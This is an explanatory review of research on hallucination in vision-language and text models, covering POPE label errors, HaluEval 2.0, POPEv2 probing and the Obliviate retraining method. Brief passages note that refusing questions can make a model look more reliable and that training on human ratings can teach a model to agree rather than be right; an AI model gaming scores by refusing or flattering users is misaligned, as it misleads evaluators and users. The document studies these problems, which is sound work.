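Errors in POPE's labels can greatly inflate a newer model's error count. *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that has a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, answer first and calls a larger one when the answer seems doubtful. On POPE, the small model settled 3,899 questions alone, without zooming in, because its confidence was at least 98%. Under the original labels, it got 234 of them wrong. The corrected labels make 137 of those answers right and exclude another 41 as ambiguous, which leaves 56 errors.

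This does not mean that wrong labels account for three quarters of all POPE errors, because these were the model's most confident answers, where the label is more likely to be wrong. Of the 234, 225 denied an object that MSCOCO lists as present, and most of the wrong labels are also of this kind. The same "Yes" questions appear in all three settings, so those 225 answers probably come from only about 75 different questions.

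### Higher scores without better sight

A training method can raise a POPE score by improving how well the model recognizes objects or by changing how readily it answers "Yes". Comparing the three settings helps to tell these apart, because only the "No" questions differ. A model that becomes more willing to say "Yes" gains on the "Yes" questions in all three settings. On the "No" questions, it loses little in the random setting, where few of the absent objects are plausible, and much more in the adversarial one.

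Ding and Zhang's results for DeepEyes-7B, a model trained to zoom into parts of a picture before answering, show this pattern.

| DeepEyes-7B | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without zooming | 89.5% | 88.3% | 87.3% |
| With zooming | 92.1% | 85.5% | 81.8% |

Ding and Zhang observe that a model given a zoomed view tends to report objects that are absent. The results from the random setting alone would suggest that zooming reduces hallucination.

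Further training can have a similar effect. Neuhaus and Hein tested InternVL2.5-26B and its MPO variant, which answered "Yes" to 58.3% of the original questions, compared with 54.0% for the standard model. The two models had almost the same F1 in the random setting, 94.5 and 94.7. In the adversarial setting, the variant answered "Yes" for 506 of the 1,500 absent objects, compared with 361 for the standard model, and its F1 was 2.4 points lower.

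Published scores are often not enough to rule out such a shift. For example, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, added a training objective that ties the model's internal representation of each image patch to the word for what the patch shows. They report accuracy only in the popular setting and do not give the share of "Yes" answers.

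| Training | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 86.23% | 86.77% |
| Ordinary training on POPE-style questions | 90.03% | 90.50% |
| The same with the new objective | 92.40% | 93.87% |
| Ordinary training on other data | not reported | 86.30% |
| Other data with the new objective | not reported | 87.90% |

About half of Qwen2.5-VL's gain came from ordinary training on POPE-style questions. When the training data came instead from RefCOCO, a set of tasks about locating objects from descriptions, the new method improved on the base model by only 1.1 points.

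The highest score in the table, Qwen2.5-VL's 93.87%, is suspiciously good. By Neuhaus and Hein's count, 9.3% of the "Yes" labels and 2.6% of the popular setting's "No" labels are wrong. A model that identified every object correctly would therefore score at most about 94% on the original labels, even if it agreed with MSCOCO on every ambiguous case. The most likely explanation for Qwen2.5-VL's score is that training on MSCOCO labels taught it, in part, how MSCOCO's labellers use words.

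### Harder tests and present use

Correcting the labels does not make POPE much harder. Neuhaus and Hein found that many models still answer more than 90% of both the "Yes" and the "No" questions correctly. They recommend adding other tests, such as DASH-B, which has a similar design but harder "No" questions.

Other researchers have extended POPE to the errors it leaves out. Pham and Schott (2024), in *H-POPE*, added questions about the colour, material and shape of objects that are in the picture. In one setting, they took the false attribute from another object in the same image, for example asking whether a road sign is green when it is a tree that is green. In the random setting, InstructBLIP answered 85.83% of the object questions correctly but 72.22% of the attribute questions. LLaVA-1.5 scored 80.85% and 66.62%.

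In the same setting, mPLUG-Owl said "Yes" to 93% of the questions about objects but only 45% of the questions about attributes. So a general habit of agreeing with the user does not fully explain its answers about objects.

Attributes are harder to label than objects, however. In one of Pham and Schott's examples, a model says that a fence is not iron because it is metal. The answer counts as wrong, since the labels list the fence as both. Some of the gap between objects and attributes may come from cases like this. The three models in the study are also old now.

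Researchers still use POPE and CHAIR to test methods that detect or reduce hallucination. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (Wen, Chen et al., 2026) uses both to test a detector that tracks how a model's attention moves across the image from layer to layer. This Wen is Xuanbing Wen of Xi'an Jiaotong University, not Ji-Rong Wen. The detector's AUC on POPE was between 81% and 83% for three open models. With InternVL-2.5, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty did slightly better.

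Label errors may lower such figures, because a good detector will not flag a correct answer that POPE mislabels as a hallucination. When Ding and Zhang switched to the corrected labels, the AUC of their own reliability measure rose from 80.5% to 89.6% with no change to the method.

### Visual errors in late 2026

More recent tests of the strongest models use broader questions than POPE does. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, some in text and some with pictures. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong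 answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. The best of eight models, GPT-6-Astra, solved 65.6% of them within three tries.

Both tests use questions selected to be hard for models, so their results are not everyday error rates. Kelly and colleagues built their questions from ones that at least one of five leading models had got wrong, and Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably. Neither test measures how often current models report absent objects, but the results do show that accuracy varies with the type of question. GPT-6-Astra solved 83.4% of the questions about fine differences between things but only 27.5% of those about counting, and POPE was not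 designed to detect counting errors.

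## Why models hallucinate and what reduces it

HaluEval and POPE only count errors. The group studied what causes hallucination and how to reduce it in two later projects, HaluEval 2.0 for text and POPEv2 for images.

### How HaluEval 2.0 scores written answers

HaluEval 2.0 contains 8,770 questions in five domains: biomedicine, finance, science, education, and an "open domain" of general-knowledge questions from HotpotQA. The model under test writes an answer, and GPT-4 extracts the factual statements from it. GPT-4 then labels each statement true, false or unknown, and only the false ones count as hallucinations. It labels them with access to the full list because one statement often supplies the background to another.

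To test this method, Li and colleagues had people label ChatGPT's answers to 1,000 of the questions. GPT-4's judgements matched the human labels from 91.5% of the time in education to 94.7% in finance. Most of ChatGPT's statements were true, which makes a high match rate easier to reach. By GPT-4's count, about 6% to 18% were false, depending on the domain, so a judge that labelled every statement true might have matched the human labels 82% to 94% of the time. The match rate alone does not show how many of the false statements GPT-4 caught.

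The test has two hallucination rates. The macro rate is the share of answers that contain at least one false statement. The micro rate is the share of false statements within each answer, averaged over all answers. Take three invented answers:

| Answer | Statements | False statements | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| C | 2 | 1 | 50% |

Two of the three answers contain an error, so the macro rate is 66.7%. The micro rate is (0 + 20 + 50) / 3, or 23.3%.

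Suppose the model had refused to answer question C. If the refusal counts as an answer without errors, the two rates fall to 33.3% and 6.7%. If the tester leaves the question out, they fall to 50% and 10%. Either way, the model looks more reliable, although its knowledge is the same. Claude 2 refused so many of the open-domain questions that Li and colleagues attached a warning to its rates on them.

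Short answers mainly lower the macro rate, because each extra statement is another chance to be wrong. In biomedicine, Alpaca had a lower macro rate than Llama 2 (7B), with errors in 53.52% of its answers against 58.71%, but a higher micro rate, at 24.42% against 20.38%. Li and colleagues attribute such reversals to some models' tendency to write shorter answers with fewer facts.

### How often models were wrong

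The table gives the macro rate, then the micro rate, for four of the eleven models.

| Domain | ChatGPT | Claude 2 | Llama 2 (13B) | Llama 2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 14.66% / 3.64% | 28.76% / 7.23% | 52.61% / 17.90% | 58.71% / 20.38% |
| Finance | 25.34% / 6.28% | 35.91% / 9.25% | 53.48% / 14.53% | 56.09% / 15.98% |
| Science | 18.27% / 4.19% | 15.21% / 3.36% | 39.11% / 10.37% | 43.58% / 11.07% |
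| Education | 33.13% / 8.37% | 36.84% / 10.13% | 62.12% / 19.30% | 66.04% / 21.64% |
| Open domain | 47.19% / 13.21% | 39.18% / 12.62% | 79.19% / 30.44% | 80.99% / 32.64% |

These rates overstate how often models err in everyday use because the team, as in HaluEval, kept the questions on which ChatGPT's repeated answers differed most. The paper's figures suggest that this kind of selection has a large effect. The experiments on causes and remedies used only the 1,000 questions that people had labelled, which the team had also picked by the similarity of ChatGPT's answers. On that subset, 48.75% of ChatGPT's biomedical answers contained an error, more than three times its rate on the full set.

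The rates also describe models from 2023, and are no guide to how often the systems of late 2026 get facts wrong.

### What made errors more likely

More training data did not steadily reduce hallucination. Li and colleagues tested 11 versions of Baichuan 2 (7B), saved after between about 0.2 and 2.4 trillion tokens of training. Scores on general tests improved as training went on, but the hallucination rate went up and down. Overall, it fell in biomedicine, science and the open domain but not in finance or education.

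The type of training data may matter more, but the evidence is weak. Li and colleagues conclude that training on specialised text greatly reduces hallucination in that field, because Galactica, trained on scientific text, had a macro hallucination rate of 41.72% in science, against 46.95% for GPT-NeoX, trained on a broader mix. But Falcon, trained mostly on web pages, had a lower rate than both, at 36.75%. The three models also differ in size and in how their developers cleaned the data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of scientific text.

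The evidence that models make more errors on rarer subjects is clearer. The team sorted the 5,000 entities that Wikipedia mentions most often into ten groups by frequency, then asked ChatGPT and Llama 2 (7B) to introduce 1,000 of them. Both models made the fewest errors on the most frequent group, which accounts for over 85% of the mentions. Wikipedia counts only approximate how often an entity appears in the models' full training data. Even the rarest group came from the 5,000 most-mentioned entities, so the experiment did not test obscure people and places, where models probably do worst.

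An error can also start with a single word. ChatGPT correctly wrote that older men have a higher risk of dying from pneumonia than older women. Li and colleagues then replaced "men" with "women" at the start of the claim and had ChatGPT continue from there. It falsely claimed that women fare worse, though it could have written that their risk is lower. A model writes one word or fragment at a time and does not go back, so an unlucky choice early in a sentence can lead to a false statement that the model would not otherwise have made. The team gives only a handful of such examples, too few to show how often this happens.

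### What reduced them

Retrieval helped most consistently. The team gave each model short extracts from the top two results of a web search for the question. The last column below is the micro rate divided by the macro rate, which gives the average share of false statements in answers that contained an error.

| Model and domain | Macro rate | Micro rate | Share false in faulty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
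| ChatGPT, open domain | 59.77% to 34.15% | 17.93% to 16.51% | 30% to 48% |
| ChatGPT, finance | 46.84% to 38.85% | 13.55% to 15.25% | 29% to 39% |
| Llama 2 (7B), open domain | 77.35% to 55.81% | 33.15% to 24.41% | 43% to 44% |

With retrieval, far fewer of ChatGPT's open-domain answers contained an error, but the micro rate hardly changed, and in finance it rose. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT wrote shorter answers when it had search results, and one false statement raises the micro rate more in a shorter answer. If so, retrieval reduced the number of false statements mainly by shortening the answers. For Llama 2, both rates fell substantially, which suggests that the search results supplied facts it lacked. Less relevant extracts led to more errors, and for most models and domains two extracts worked better than five or ten.

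Self-correction reduced hallucination only in the largest Llama 2 model, with 70B parameters. Li and colleagues told Llama 2 models to check their own answers and rewrite them if they found a mistake, up to five times. The 7B and 13B models sometimes made their answers worse because they treated correct statements as doubtful. Asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced ChatGPT's errors in most domains but raised Llama 2 (7B)'s macro hallucination rate in biomedicine from 69.12% to 77.84%.

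The team also trained two small models with reinforcement learning, using pairs of hallucinated answers and GPT-4's corrected versions. Alpaca's macro hallucination rate fell from 65.34% to 55.29% in the open domain but only from 47.95% to 47.00% in science, where its micro rate rose slightly.

### Guessing, refusing and reasoning

A later paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that models keep hallucinating partly because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer instead subtracted one point, the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average, and the model would do better to abstain. The paper therefore proposes changing the scoring of existing tests rather than adding new hallucination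 tests.

HaluEval 2.0 has the opposite fault, because a model that refused every question would make no false statements. A score that is hard to game in either direction has to count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses this account alongside two others. The first is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, though it does not establish how often a model must be wrong on the questions people actually ask. The second is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can teach a model to agree rather than to be right. More encouragingly, larger models have usable internal signals of their uncertainty.

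*KnowRL* (2025) reports high levels of hallucination even in models trained to reason at length. It attributes this to training that rewards only the final answer, which leaves false claims in the reasoning uncorrected, and proposes also rewarding factual accuracy in the reasoning.

### Small checkers and slow answers

Wen's group built two systems for text. *Small Agent Can Also Rock! Empowering Small Language Models as Hallucination Detector* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, HaluAgent, a small model trained to check text sentence by sentence with tools such as a search engine and a calculator. It learned from 2,017 worked examples that GPT-4 produced. The 7B version's accuracy on five kinds of task rose from 46.44% to 79.70%, above GPT-4 without tools (69.76%) but below GPT-4 with the same tools (85.10%). The tools therefore account for much of the gain, and one of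 them, which checks whether an answer is relevant and consistent, runs on GPT-4.

With HaluSearch, a model drafts several possible next sentences at each step and completes the answer several times from each one. A second model scores the completions for signs of hallucination, and the search continues from the most promising sentences. In *Think More, Hallucinate Less*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) report that this raised Llama 3.1 (8B)'s accuracy on HaluEval's questions from 35.6% to 45.4%. GPT-4 scored the drafts and graded the final answers, which could favour the method, but accuracy still reached 42.6% with a scorer trained from Llama itself. The full search took 53.3 seconds per question. Searching only when a trained switch predicted that hallucination was very likely cut this to 25.4 seconds but lowered accuracy to 37.6%. Search can only bring out what the model already knows.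 On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, it raised Llama's accuracy from 3.0% to only 8.5%.

More reasoning does not always help models with images. *Learning to Think Fast and Slow for Visual Language Models* (2025) found that a model that switches between short and long reasoning hallucinated less than competing models, and attributes this to the switching rather than to longer reasoning.

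### POPEv2: hiding an object the model has seen

The group's first POPE study had suggested that models report objects that appeared often in their training data. POPEv2 tests this on training images. Li and colleagues took 500 pictures from MSCOCO's training set, chose an object in each that filled 5% to 25% of the picture, and covered it with a black rectangle. People checked that the object was no longer visible. The model then answers POPE's yes-or-no question about the object for both versions. The right answer is "Yes" for the original and "No" for the altered copy.

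| Model | Accuracy | Recall | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 72.2% | 95.4% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (7B) | 79.5% | 92.8% | 66.2% |
| InternVL2 (26B) | 76.1% | 87.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2-VL (2B) | 91.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 87.0% | 96.2% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 79.4% | 94.6% | 64.2% |

About half the time, LLaVA-1.5 reported that the hidden object was present. Among the Qwen2-VL models, the largest did worst on the altered pictures and the smallest did best. The smallest model is somewhat more likely to answer "No", but its accuracy is also higher, so this tendency doesn't fully explain the result. The other model families show no such decline with size. InternVL2's true negative rate, for example, stayed between 64% and 65% from 4B to 26B parameters. These results suggest that a larger language model does not solve the problem by itself.

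Covering part of an image with a black rectangle is an odd test of sight, however, because the rest of the image can suggest what is hidden. If the rectangle covers the middle of a sofa, with a dog lead and a chewed toy beside it, a person might reasonably guess that it hides a dog. Some of the false "Yes" answers may be inferences of this kind, and a larger model could be better at making them.

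POPEv2's main results also cannot show that training on a picture makes models do worse on it, since all the pictures come from training data. Li and colleagues therefore built a second set from MSCOCO images outside the training set. LLaVA-1.5 had a higher F1 on those, which supports their explanation, but for only one of the models.

### Where in the model the error arises

The researchers next asked whether LLaVA-1.5 (7B) fails to register that the object is gone, or registers it but still answers wrongly. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Each probe averages the vectors at one point in the model and applies a single linear layer to decide whether the picture contains a dog. They trained the probes on ordinary pictures, half of them with dogs, and tested them on 177 pictures in which a black rectangle covered the dog.

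At the vision encoder, the probes were right 100% of the time. Their accuracy fell as the picture's vectors passed through the language model, but was still 94.92% (168 pictures) just before the model's final layer, the output head. The model's own answers were right for only 80.79% (143 pictures). Li and colleagues conclude that the fault lies mainly in the output head.

The experiment does establish that information about the missing dog survives to the end of the model. It does not establish that the output head is to blame, for several reasons:

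- The probe had thousands of examples of one question to learn from, and it averages many vectors. The output head reads a single vector and has to serve for every word the model can write. Earlier layers may simply have failed to put the information where the head could use it.
- The right answer was "No" for all 177 test pictures. A probe that always answered "No" would have scored 100%, so a probe that merely leaned that way on unfamiliar pictures would look better than it was.
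- The team tested one model and one kind of object.

They also show that when the model captions a picture containing a remote control, it gives higher scores to absent objects that often appear with one, such as a TV. But those scores depend on both the last vector and the output head, so we can't tell from them which is responsible.

Internal signals can also mislead by largely measuring where a word appears. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that use a model's internal activity to find invented objects in captions. Hallucinations tend to come late in a caption, and scoring each object by how late it appears gave an average AUC of 79.7% over six models, compared with 81.3% for the best internal detector. When the researchers deleted the sentences before an object, the scores of two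 attention-based detectors fell, and the change in the object's position accounted for 93% and 98% of the fall. The finding concerns captions, not the POPEv2 probes, but it shows why a high score from an internal signal needs a check on what the signal measures.

### Obliviate: retraining the last layer

Obliviate is the remedy that Li and colleagues derived from the probing experiment. It works in four steps.

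1. The model writes new captions for pictures from its own training data.
2. A program compares them with the original captions and finds the objects that the model made up.
3. It cuts out the phrase around each invented object, such as "the room also contains a clock". The phrase stops at commas, full stops and correctly named objects, so that the model does not unlearn true content.
4. The team retrains the output head, about 2% of the model's parameters, and leaves everything else fixed.

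The retraining minimises a loss with two parts:

L = L_AR + α × L_DB

L_AR is the usual training loss, the sum of −log *p* over the words of the correct text, where *p* is the probability the model gives each word. It falls as those words become more likely. L_DB is the sum of log *p* over the invented phrases, without the minus sign, so it falls as they become less likely. For example, if a word's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.1, its log *p* drops from −0.69 to −2.30.

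The number α sets the balance. Because log *p* can fall without limit, training can reduce the loss by degrading the model's text if α is too large. In the team's tests on LLaVA-1.5 (7B), an α of 0.02 worked best, while 0.05 produced some repetitive text and more hallucination than 0.01.

In the table below, the recall figures after retraining are calculated from the published true negative rates and shares of "Yes" answers. The last column is the share of captions with an invented object in Object HalBench, a separate captioning test.

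| Model | True negative rate | Recall | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 49.0% to 84.2% | 95.4% to 82.0% | 46.7% to 34.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (13B) | 65.8% to 70.4% | 94.4% to 91.6% | 19.7% to 19.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 77.8% to 90.4% | 96.2% to 92.2% | 15.7% to 15.3% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 64.2% to 90.4% | 94.6% to 85.0% | 15.4% to 15.2% |

LLaVA-1.5 correctly rejected 176 more hidden objects after retraining but missed 67 more visible ones. Its accuracy on this test rose from 72.2% to 83.1%, but part of the change is a shift towards answering "No". As with POPE, such a shift can raise a score without improving the model's ability to recognise objects.

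The captions are a useful check because a habit of answering "No" cannot directly improve them. LLaVA-1.5 invented fewer objects in its captions, but the five newer models that the team retrained improved by only 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

Retraining only the output head of LLaVA-NeXT (7B) also took less GPU time, at 10 hours. Retraining the whole model took 26 hours and lowered the POPEv2 score. The output head is therefore a good place to intervene, whether or not the bias begins there.

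### Marking the false claim

The group's Perceval system extends the idea of penalising only the false part of an answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every word the same credit or blame, based on the final result. In *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to pick out false claims about the picture, and reduced the credit for those words alone. On V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL (3B) from 80.10% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 83.25%. V* has only 191 pictures, so the gain is about six more right answers. Perceval can also work while a model is answering. It cuts the response off just before the first false claim, and the model continues from there. With up to 16 attempts, this reached 89.53%, against 85.86% for taking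 the most common of 16 separate answers.
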